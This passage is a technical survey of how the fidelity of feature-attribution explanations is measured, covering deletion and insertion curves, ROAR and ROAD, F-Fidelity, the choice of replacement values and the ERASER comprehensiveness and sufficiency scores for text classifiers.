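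Studies of network intrusion detection often measure fidelity with a correlation. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) replaces random sets of features with a baseline value and correlates the sum of their attributions with the change in the classifier's output. This assumes that feature contributions add up, so an accurate explanation can get a low score if the classifier relies on strong interactions between features. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) replaces each top-ranked feature with its mean and correlates the size of its attribution with the change in the classifier's score. It compares standard explanations with versions adapted to network protocols. For LIME, the correlation changed sign between the two versions in 5 of 12 comparisons,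 including every comparison on a deep network. A negative correlation means that features with larger attributions tended to have smaller effects.

Redundant features cause a further difficulty in security data, because many measurements of a file reflect the same underlying property. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) analyses a version of Shapley values in which $v(S)$ is the classifier's expected output given the values of the features in $S$. Suppose $m$ features carry identical information and the classifier uses only one of them. Whichever is added to $S$ first supplies all of that information, and the others add nothing. Each feature is first in $1/m$ of the random orders, so each receives $1/m$ of the credit, including those that the classifier never uses.

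Mohseni and colleagues also added exact copies of 20 features to a malware detector built from decision trees. The detector's accuracy did not change, but the total attribution of the original features fell by 49.5%, close to the 50% the formula predicts for $m = 2$. If the trees use the copies in some of their decisions, giving the copies credit is correct, but if they do not, half of the explanation concerns features that have no effect on the output. Changing only the copies and querying the detector again would distinguish these two cases, but the attributions alone do not.

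## Retraining after deletion: the ROAR benchmark and the choice of replacement value

Deleting the top-ranked features may lower a classifier's score because those features mattered, or because the damaged input is so unlike the training data that the network would have failed whichever features were missing. The ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) benchmark tries to separate these explanations by training a new network on the damaged inputs. This removes the mismatch with the training data but introduces other sources of error.

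### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve records the classifier's output for a class $c$ as one replaces the features that an explanation ranks highest, one after another. An insertion curve starts with every feature replaced and restores the features in the same order. Let $x_{-k}$ be the input with its $k$ top-ranked features replaced, and $x_{+k}$ the input in which only those $k$ features keep their original values. The areas under the two curves are

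$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} f_c(x_{-k}), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} f_c(x_{+k}).$$

A good explanation has a small deletion area and a large insertion area. Warnecke and colleagues computed the deletion area for security classifiers.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, replaced whole regions of an image, once from the most relevant region down and once from the least relevant region up. Their score is the average gap between the two curves over $L$ steps,

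$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl[f(x_k^{\text{least first}}) - f(x_k^{\text{most first}})\bigr],$$

averaged over many images. Removing the least relevant regions leaves the most relevant ones in place, so with the same replacement value the upper curve is an insertion curve read backwards.

Deletion and insertion often use different replacement values. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, who introduced both metrics in 2018, used black pixels for deletion and a blurred copy of the photograph for insertion. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) describes this as the standard convention and follows it.

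### The out-of-distribution objection

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much the replacement itself can lower accuracy. They used ResNet-50, a convolutional network that correctly classifies 76.68% of the test photographs in the ImageNet data set. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the mean colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained a new network of the same design on photographs altered in the same way, and it reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed to identify the class, so missing information cannot explain the original network's drop to 0.5%.

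Deletion without retraining still measures how the original network responds to mostly grey photographs. But a user normally wants to know which pixels mattered in an ordinary photograph, and the response to a damaged one may be a poor guide to that. According to *Back to the Baseline*, earlier work found that a network's output on such damaged inputs depends partly on its random initial weights, which users would not expect an explanation to reflect.

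### How ROAR works and what it found

ROAR compares attribution methods over a whole data set:

1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from random initial weights on the damaged training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test images. Low accuracy is good, because it means that the explanation found the pixels that carry the information.
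5. Repeat the training five times for each method and removal level, and average the results.

Hooker and colleagues applied this to ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds). They tested the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass. They also tested three methods that combine the attributions of 15 noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad averages the attributions, SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance. The two controls, a random ranking and a filter that highlights edges, ignore the network. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks with 90% of the pixels removed. Its results for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad use the plain gradient.

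| | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged images | 76.68% | 84.54% | 66.65% |
| Random | 63.53% | 68.37% | 38.12% |
| Edge filter | 65.94% | 69.58% | 44.33% |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 78.36% | 56.08% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 80.87% | 60.30% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% | 75.69% | 59.76% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% | 8.34% | 12.40% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% | 15.69% | 9.23% |

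The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than random selection at this level, although guided backpropagation narrowly beat random selection when only 10% of the pixels were removed. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than the methods it averages, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat random selection by more than 25 percentage points on every data set.

The basic methods failed partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by their signed attributions, so a pixel with a large negative value counted as one of the least important. When they squared the attributions before ranking, all three methods did slightly better than random selection.

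Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest. In this test, higher accuracy indicates a better method, and the order of the methods changes. With 10% of the ImageNet pixels kept, accuracy was 70.38% for integrated gradients, 63.60% for random selection and 53.38% for VarGrad. Integrated gradients also beat VarGrad on the other two data sets. They consider this test poor at telling methods apart, but the gap of 17 percentage points between integrated gradients and VarGrad on ImageNet is hard to dismiss.

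The arrangement of the pixels may explain the reversal. Hooker and colleagues observed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared seem to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove more widely scattered pixels. When the selected pixels are scattered, a new network can recognise the object from either those pixels or the rest of the image.

### A different network

ROAR scores a retrained network, not the one that the explanation describes. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR therefore indicates how well a method identifies the key features of the data set, whereas a deletion curve measures a particular model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too.

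High accuracy after retraining is weaker evidence that an explanation is wrong. Suppose every photograph of a boat shows both a hull and water, and the original network uses only the water. A faithful explanation highlights the water, so ROAR removes it. The new network learns to recognise hulls and accuracy stays high, which gives the explanation a bad score. An explanation that highlighted both would get a better score, although half of it would be wrong. Hooker and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy at several removal levels, because accuracy should drop sharply once the last redundant feature is removed. This can reveal redundancy, but not which of the redundant features the original network used.

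Their own validation of ROAR illustrates the difference between explaining a model and explaining the data. They generated inputs with 16 features,

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10},$$

where $z$, $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ are random, $a$ and $d$ are fixed vectors, and the class is whether $z$ is positive. Only the first four entries of $a$ are non-zero, so only four features contain information about the class. Hooker and colleagues then scored a ranking that was deliberately back to front, with the 12 uninformative features at the top. Without retraining, the accuracy of a linear model fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it stayed level until the informative features began to disappear, at 75%.

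They conclude that ROAR gives the correct result, but the 12 features may well matter to the original model. All 16 features share the noise $\eta$, which is usually much larger than the signal $az/10$, and a linear model can use the 12 to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four. Removing the 12 then disrupts the subtraction. The deletion test detects this dependence, while ROAR shows that a new model can work without those features. The ranking is therefore reversed for the data, but it may still describe the original model correctly.

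### The shape of the mask

Replacing the selected pixels with a single colour leaves a visible mask that a new network can learn from. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out early that the positions of the missing pixels give the retrained network additional cues. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give the example of a classifier that detects whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation selects the object. After the object is removed, the hole shows which side it was on, so the new network can still classify every image perfectly and ROAR gives the explanation the worst possible score.

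They analyse the problem with mutual information, $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the damaged image, then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x').$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. ROAR ought to measure only the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixel values. The second term is the information the mask alone carries about the class. The third term would cancel the second if the mask were hard to recover from the image. But when all the missing pixels have the same colour, the image shows exactly where they were, so the third term is zero.

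To estimate how much class information the masks leak, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone. It reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

ROAD (RemOve And Debias), an alternative to ROAR, makes the mask harder to detect. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all their values together. It then queries the original network without retraining.

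Rong and colleagues used this replacement to rank eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10. They ranked the methods twice, once by removing the most relevant pixels first and once by removing the least relevant first. With a fixed colour and retraining, the two rankings had a rank correlation of −0.01. With the neighbour average, the correlation rose to 0.61. SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients had been the worst of four related methods in one order and the best in the other, but with the neighbour average it was the best of them in both.

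The neighbour average also made retraining largely unnecessary. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, the correlation between rankings with and without retraining was 0.84, up from 0.15 with a fixed colour. Scoring one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 65 minutes with ROAR. ROAD also avoids the objection that the retrained network differs from the one being explained.

Agreement between the two orders suggests that ROAD has removed an artefact, but they could still agree on a wrong ranking. ROAD's averaging of neighbouring values is also hard to transfer to sequences. The average of two neighbouring sensor readings is usually a plausible reading, but the average of two bytes of machine code may be an unrelated instruction, and words cannot be averaged.

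### A preference for blurred attributions

The shape of the removed region can also affect the score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of choosing pixels at random on CUB-200, a data set of bird photographs. With 90% of the pixels removed, a retrained network was 62% accurate if the removed pixels were scattered and 5.3% accurate if they formed a single rectangle. ROAR would therefore rate the rectangle as far better, although neither selection uses any information about the original network. VarGrad tends to remove connected regions, so its success against scattered random pixels is weaker evidence than it looks.

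Song and colleagues then blurred the attributions from several methods before ranking the pixels. Gaussian blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found that smoothing one method's attributions made its ROAR result as good as the best.

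Blurring an attribution uses neither the image nor the network, so by the data processing inequality it cannot add information about the network. Song and colleagues correctly conclude that a better ROAR score is not, by itself, evidence that an attribution contains more such information. But blurring may still make the ranking more accurate, because averaging neighbouring values can cancel noise in the attribution, and in that case the better score may be justified. The test with random rectangles is stronger evidence of bias, because cancelling noise cannot make a random selection more accurate.

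### Fine-tuning on random masks

F-Fidelity is a compromise between ROAR and testing the original network. Zheng and colleagues fine-tune one copy $f'$ of the classifier on inputs from which they have removed random features, up to a fraction $\beta$ of the $d$ features. This trains the copy to handle missing features without using any explanation, so the masks used in fine-tuning cannot reveal the class. They then use this copy to score every explanation method.

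To score an explanation, one takes its $s$ top-ranked features and removes only a random part of them, at most $\beta d$, so that the damage is no greater than in the fine-tuning. The score is the resulting loss of accuracy,

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[f'(x_i) = y_i] - P\bigl[f'(\tilde{x}_i) = y_i\bigr]\Bigr),$$

where $y_i$ is the correct class of the input $x_i$, $\tilde{x}_i$ is the damaged input, and the probability is over the random choice of features to remove. A second score does the same for the features outside the top $s$, where a small loss is good.

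To test the metric itself, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to an explanation, producing six versions. They assumed the correct order was from least to most noise and checked which metrics recovered it. The table gives rank correlations for removing top-ranked features, with the signs arranged so that 1 is the correct order and −1 the exact reverse. "Partial removal" removes a random part of the top features without the fine-tuning. Grad-CAM produces coarse, smooth attributions from a late layer of an image network.

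| Data and explanation | Plain deletion | ROAR | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Activity sensors, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
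| Boiler faults, integrated gradients | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, integrated gradients | 1.00 | not tested | 1.00 | 1.00 |

F-Fidelity is the only metric that never reverses the expected order, in which noisier explanations score worse. For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR inverts this order almost exactly. A preference for blurred attributions does not explain that result, so it cannot be ROAR's only bias. In most rows, partial removal alone does as well as F-Fidelity, so much of the improvement comes from removing fewer features, and fine-tuning matters only in the harder cases.

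The sequence classifiers in the table are LSTMs. On the two time series data sets, all four metrics ranked the explanations in nearly the right order when they removed top-ranked time steps. They differed more when they kept those steps and removed others. In this second test, the correlation with the right order on the boiler data was 0.22 for plain deletion, 0.36 for ROAR, 0.53 for partial removal and 0.86 for F-Fidelity.

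Plain deletion was already almost perfect on text, both for film reviews and for a data set of yes-or-no questions. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to text classifiers being robust to missing words, which the next section discusses. They recommend removing features at random to measure how much a classifier's accuracy falls, and using plain deletion if it falls only slightly.

The test of F-Fidelity compares an explanation only with noisier versions of itself, so it provides no direct evidence that the metric ranks different explanation methods correctly. The test also relies on noise making the explanation worse, which happens only if the explanation was good to begin with.

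Part of the objection to ROAR also applies to F-Fidelity, because the fine-tuned copy is not the network being explained. In the boat example, random masking would sometimes hide the water during fine-tuning, so the copy would learn to use hulls as well. Removing the water would then have little effect on the copy, although the original network depends on it. However, the copy starts from the original weights, and any distortion is the same for all the methods being compared.

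### Which replacement value

Without retraining, deletion scores depend on the values that replace the missing features, even for a linear classifier. For example, $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ outputs 5 at the input $(1,3)$. Replacing feature $x_i$ with a value $b_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - b_i)$, where $w_i$ is the feature's weight. The table gives the deletion area for both deletion orders, first with zeros as replacement values and then with the features' averages, which are 0 and 2 here.

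| Replacement values | $x_1$ first | $x_2$ first | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | $x_2$ first |
| 0 and 2 | 2.5 | 3.0 | $x_1$ first |

Both results are correct, because $x_2$ contributes more to the output relative to an input of zeros, and $x_1$ contributes more relative to an average input.

*Back to the Baseline* proves that, for linear classifiers in general, the best deletion order depends on how the features are altered. If the replacement value is zero, gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion all give the best possible order. If one adds random noise to the features instead, the best order depends on the weights alone, so these methods can lose their advantage.

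The paper's experiments on deep networks cover more than 15 attribution methods, over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 11 replacement values, including zero, the mean, noise, local averages and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking of the methods changed substantially with the replacement value. The insertion ranking was much more stable, but this was because the insertion curve starts from an image containing only the replacement value, and on average 80% of the area under the curve came from images far outside the training distribution. A method can therefore score well on insertion by first restoring the pixels that make the image look normal.

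A good replacement value would remove the information in the pixels and still leave an image that resembles the training data. None of the existing values did both, and those that removed more information also moved the image further from the training data. For most of them, the networks confidently assigned a class to images containing only the replacement value, so these values were not neutral.

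Filling the gap with realistic content does not solve this. *Back to the Baseline* discusses a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. An explanation correctly selects the snow, the filling algorithm paints in new snow, and the score stays high as if the snow did not matter. The paper proposes finding a separate replacement image for each network, chosen to bring the inputs to the final layer as close to zero as possible. This image offered a better trade-off than the other replacement values. However, an image that is neutral for one network is not neutral for another, which complicates comparisons between networks.

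The reference image inside an attribution method matters in a similar way. Some recent versions of integrated gradients replace the straight line from a black image with a curved path from a generative model. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, kept the straight line but started it from random noise. This matched or beat two of the generative methods on deletion and insertion, on three data sets and two classifiers. The improvement that earlier papers attributed to the curved paths could therefore have come from abandoning the black image.

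### Attributions trained on the metric

One can also train a system to optimise the insertion and deletion areas, since they are computable. Møller and colleagues do this with Ra-NEM, a second network that takes the internal activations of an image classifier as input and outputs a score for every pixel. They choose a random number $k$, keep the $k$ pixels with the highest scores, and replace the rest with black, a blurred copy or noise. They then train Ra-NEM to raise the classifier's probability for the class it originally predicted. The average of this probability over random values of $k$ is the insertion area, so the training maximises the metric almost directly.

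Ra-NEM was trained on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested on 1,000 others, with the insertion area minus the deletion area as the score. It averaged 0.494 over four classifiers, compared with 0.374 for integrated gradients and 0.422 for RISE, a black-box method that averages the classifier's outputs over many random masks. Ra-NEM ranked first on three classifiers but fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.139 below RISE.

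*Back to the Baseline* found that this difference between the two areas also depends on the replacement value. Møller and colleagues checked this on one classifier, ConvNeXt, using the same replacement value for both areas:

| Replacement value | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

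The methods rank in the same order in every row, although Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrinks from 0.199 with zeros to 0.063 with blurring. But Ra-NEM was trained on all three kinds of replacement, so the table does not show how well it would perform with a fourth.

Optimising the areas is legitimate if fidelity means finding the pixels that sustain a prediction when the others are black or blurred. In that case, Ra-NEM's scores mean that other methods often fail to find the best pixels. But if the areas are only a proxy for which pixels influenced the prediction on the intact photograph, a high score means less after such training, because Ra-NEM could learn to select pixels that produce the class against a black background but had little influence in the original image. It could even select pixels whose outline resembles the object, much as the masks revealed the class in Rong and colleagues'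 experiment.

The additional checks do not rule out that Ra-NEM exploits the classifier's response to black backgrounds. Møller and colleagues randomised the classifiers' weights and found that Ra-NEM's attributions changed almost completely, with a rank correlation of 0.051 between old and new. Ra-NEM therefore probably does not just outline objects regardless of the classifier, but a system that exploited the response to black backgrounds would also pass this check. They also measured how much of an image they had to replace before the predicted class changed. Ra-NEM needed the least on ResNet-50, 16.8% compared with 24.2% for RISE, but the replacement value was zero, again a value Ra-NEM had seen in training.

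A high score may also have little to do with the tuning. Kavak and Wachinger criticise DiffIG, a version of integrated gradients that steers its paths with a system trained to predict DiffIG's test score. They point out that in the DiffIG paper's experiments, the method kept 96% to 99% of its best score with this steering switched off. Most of the gain seems to have come from averaging over many paths, which requires no training on the metric.

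## Deleting words: the ERASER tests for text classifiers

Missing words usually disrupt a classifier of ordinary text far less than missing pixels disrupt an image classifier. A removal test on text also needs no replacement value, since one can delete a word and close the gap. Testing the original network without retraining is therefore easier to defend for text than for images. The standard tests come from *ERASER* (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning), a benchmark that DeYoung, Jain and colleagues introduced in 2019.

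### Data sets and human rationales

ERASER combines seven data sets. In four of them, the task is to determine whether a film review is positive or negative (Movies), whether a text supports or refutes a claim (FEVER), whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it (e-SNLI), or what a clinical trial found (Evidence Inference). The other three, BoolQ, MultiRC and CoS-E, consist of questions with a limited choice of answers. The average text has 16 tokens in e-SNLI and 4,761 in Evidence Inference.

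For each example, human annotators marked a rationale, meaning the words or sentences that support the correct label. DeYoung and colleagues report agreement between annotators for six data sets, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.62 to 0.85, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A rationale may omit some of the evidence. For instance, the original annotators of the film reviews could stop once they had marked enough to justify the label, so DeYoung and colleagues collected complete rationales for some of the test data.

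Agreement with these rationales measures plausibility, so ERASER has two separate scores for fidelity.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let $f(x)$ be the probability of the class that the classifier predicts for a text $x$, and let $R$ be the set of words that an explanation selects. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } R),$$
$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(R \text{ alone}).$$

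High comprehensiveness is good, because it means that the classifier needed the selected words. High sufficiency is bad, despite the name, because it means that the selected words alone do not sustain the prediction. (Some later papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that high is good.)

An attribution ranks all the words rather than selecting a fixed set, so DeYoung and colleagues compute both scores for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results.

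ERASER compared attention weights, gradients and LIME as ways of ranking tokens. For five data sets, the classifier was an LSTM on top of BERT, a transformer pretrained on a large body of text. For the two data sets with the longest texts, it was an LSTM with simpler word vectors. Agreement with the human rationales was measured as the area under a precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every marked token ranks above every unmarked one.

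| | Movies: agreement | Comp. (high is good) | Suff. (low is good) | e-SNLI: agreement | Comp. | Suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency on six of the seven data sets, and the gradient did best on the other, Evidence Inference. Attention matched the human rationales best on five data sets, so someone judging the methods by how sensible their highlighted words looked would have picked it, but its comprehensiveness was below the gradient's on all seven. On film reviews, LIME had the best fidelity scores of the three methods but matched the human rationales worst.

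LIME may lead partly because the test deletes words, just as LIME does. Han and colleagues found that methods score better when they resemble the test in this way.

The random baseline shows that these classifiers are robust to deletion. With BERT, deleting random tokens lowered the probability by an average of only 0.03 to 0.08 on each of the five data sets, although the largest deletion removed half the text. Keeping only random tokens lowered it by 0.08 to 0.49. Some of that larger drop reflects missing information, but a few isolated words are also a much more unusual input than a text with gaps. The out-of-distribution objection to removal tests is therefore more serious for sufficiency than for comprehensiveness.

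### AND, OR and a one-word rationale

Suppose an explanation of AND or OR at the input $(1,1)$ selects only the first feature. Deleting a feature sets it to 0.

| Function | Output at $(1,1)$ | $x_1$ deleted | Only $x_1$ kept | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A single-feature explanation of AND passes the comprehensiveness test and fails the sufficiency test, and the reverse holds for OR. Together, the two scores distinguish these functions, although LIME with a wide kernel gives them identical coefficients. Either score alone would be misleading, because the explanation is the same in both cases and no other single feature would do better.

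*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) gives real examples of both patterns. In one e-SNLI pair, the first sentence says that a man "sits" on a couch and the second says that he is "laying" down on it. The human rationale consists of those two words. When the scores are converted to ERASER's direction, the rationale has a comprehensiveness of 0.999 and a sufficiency of 0.998, almost exactly the scores of AND. The two words affect the prediction only in combination with other words. A phrase such as "very little positive" would behave the same way if the explanation selected only "little".

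The counterpart of OR is a hostile Wikipedia comment that contains two insults, only one of which the annotator marked. The marked insult has a comprehensiveness of 0.001 and a sufficiency of 0 because the classifier can detect the attack from either insult. If a film review called the acting "superb" and the script "brilliant", an explanation that selected only one of these words would get similar scores.

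If the rationale contains both features, AND and OR each get a perfect comprehensiveness of 1 and a perfect sufficiency of 0. Longer rationales generally score better. A rationale that contains the whole text always has a sufficiency of 0, although it explains nothing. Comparisons between methods are therefore fair only if the methods select the same number of words.

Even a complete rationale can have a comprehensiveness of 0 if the classifier predicts the same class for an empty text. For example, XOR outputs 0 at both $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$, so deleting both features leaves the prediction unchanged, although changing either feature alone would reverse it. Carton and colleagues observed a related problem in a detector of personal attacks that labels an empty comment harmless. For a friendly comment, a rationale with no words was almost perfectly sufficient. They propose dividing comprehensiveness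 by $f(x) - f(\text{empty text})$, the drop when everything is deleted, and rescaling sufficiency in a similar way.

They also found a way to tell redundant words from words that depend on each other. They remove random words from a complete rationale, which returns them to the rest of the text, and compute both scores again. For OR, removing one of the two features from the rationale reduces comprehensiveness from 1 to 0 and leaves sufficiency at 0. For AND, the same removal leaves comprehensiveness at 1 and worsens sufficiency from 0 to 1. In their experiments, human rationales for film reviews and personal attacks looked more like OR, while those for tasks that compare a text with a claim or a question tended to look more like AND.

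Human rationales did not score especially well on comprehensiveness or sufficiency. With RoBERTa, a more accurate successor to BERT, they scored only 0.3 to 0.5 on comprehensiveness. On five of six data sets, they had worse sufficiency with RoBERTa than with logistic regression or a random forest, which are simpler and less accurate. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025) reports a similar pattern for classifiers that identify the primary site of a cancer from medical reports. Rationales marked by experts were about as sufficient as those in earlier non-clinical work but less comprehensive. This would happen if the medical reports mentioned the site in several places.

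### Known answers and word deletion in LSTMs

An explanation method can do well on word-deletion tests and still fail on a task with a known answer. Arras and colleagues found this with two experiments on LSTMs. Several methods perfectly recovered the two added numbers in their addition task. Their subtraction task is harder because the network must also keep track of order. It receives a sequence containing two positive numbers at unknown positions and must subtract the later one from the earlier one.

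The correct explanation is known because the output is $n_a - n_b$. It gives the first number a relevance of $n_a$, the second $-n_b$, and everything else zero, so the correlations between the two numbers and their relevances should be 1 and −1. Arras and colleagues trained 50 LSTMs, each with a single memory cell, and averaged the results.

In the other experiment, an LSTM sorted sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Arras and colleagues deleted up to three words from each correctly classified sentence, starting with the most relevant, and measured the loss of accuracy. They scaled the result so that deleting words at random scores 0 and deleting them in the order given by occlusion, computed on probabilities, scores 100. The table includes occlusion computed on raw scores. Contextual decomposition, a method from Murdoch and colleagues, separates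 a phrase's contribution to the LSTM's state from everything else.

| | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Relevance on the two numbers | Word deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | −1 | 100% | |
| LRP (signal takes all) | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99.3% | 97 |
| Gradient times input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98.3% | 66 |
| Occlusion | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25.4% | 96 |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.259 | −0.500 | 49.4% | 92 |

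All four methods passed the addition test. Occlusion and contextual decomposition failed the subtraction test but scored above 90 for word deletion. Gradient times input passed the subtraction test but did much worse on word deletion, and only LRP did well on both.

Arras and colleagues suspect that occlusion fails because every training sequence had two relevant numbers, and the network becomes unreliable when one is missing. Replacing a vector with zeros is also a problem, even at positions that should not matter, because every vector in the training sequences has one non-zero entry. This may be why three quarters of occlusion's relevance fell on such positions. Arras and colleagues attribute the failure of contextual decomposition to gates that are almost fully open or closed, where its linear approximation is inaccurate.

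Occlusion has the same advantage as LIME in a test that deletes words. LRP's score of 97 is better evidence, because LRP never deletes anything. However, LRP's success on the arithmetic tasks may depend on the network being tiny. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) reports that LRP's results get worse as the LSTM gains memory cells. One possible reason is that the larger network also stores the numbers in its gates, and this version of LRP assigns no relevance to gates.

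### Comparing scores between classifiers

The same comprehensiveness can be excellent for one classifier and poor for another. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrate this with two linear functions of four features, all equal to 1:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4,$$
$$f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4.$$

The weights explain both functions perfectly. Deleting the features of $f_1$ one at a time, from the largest weight down, successively lowers the output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, an average of 0.75. For $f_2$ the average is 0.9. The second explanation scores better only because $f_2$ concentrates its weight on one feature.

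Interactions have a similar effect. Edin and colleagues combined two ORs with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and did the same with two ANDs. They then searched every possible deletion order.

| | Best comprehensiveness | Best sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Two ORs | 0.6 | 0.325 |
| Two ANDs | 0.925 | 0.65 |

No explanation method could reach a comprehensiveness of 0.7 on the ORs or a sufficiency below 0.5 on the ANDs. These limits vary as much between real classifiers. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible comprehensiveness averaged about 0.3 for one RoBERTa classifier and 0.8 for one BERT classifier.

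Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score by the range that is possible for that classifier and text:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}.$$

Trying every order of deleting the words is feasible only for texts of about 12 words or fewer. A search that keeps only the most promising orders can handle longer texts, and takes about a minute for a text of 100 tokens.

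Edin and colleagues tested twelve classifiers and eight explanation methods. For a fixed classifier, normalisation hardly changed the ranking of methods, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 on the longer texts. For a fixed method, it changed the ranking of classifiers much more, with correlations between 0.25 and 1. The lack of normalisation should therefore matter little when ERASER compares LIME, the gradient and attention on the same classifier. It does undermine claims that one classifier is easier to explain than another, and Edin and colleagues found eleven papers at leading conferences that compare unnormalised scores between classifiers. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses both ERASER scores to study how removing attention layers from a language model affects explanations. It faces the same difficulty, since a model with fewer layers may have a different range of possible scores.

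The scores also depend on how a classifier treats fragments of text that no user would submit. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, added a component that detects such fragments and changes the output only for them. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness score for attention rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and explanations for intact reviews stayed the same.

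### Large language models as classifiers

A large language model can act as a classifier if the prompt tells it to answer with a single word such as "Positive" or "Negative". In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) tested eight explanation methods and a random baseline on Llama (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). They used three classification tasks and two tasks with free-text answers.

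They started from an existing "soft" version of the two ERASER scores. Instead of keeping a fixed number of top-ranked words, the soft test keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution $s_i$, scaled to between 0 and 1. It then measures the distance $\Delta$ between the model's original output probabilities and the new ones. With $\Delta_0$ as the distance when the whole input is blank, soft sufficiency is

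$$\frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta)}{\Delta_0},$$

and here a high value is good. Soft comprehensiveness removes words with probability $s_i$ and divides the resulting distance by $\Delta_0$.

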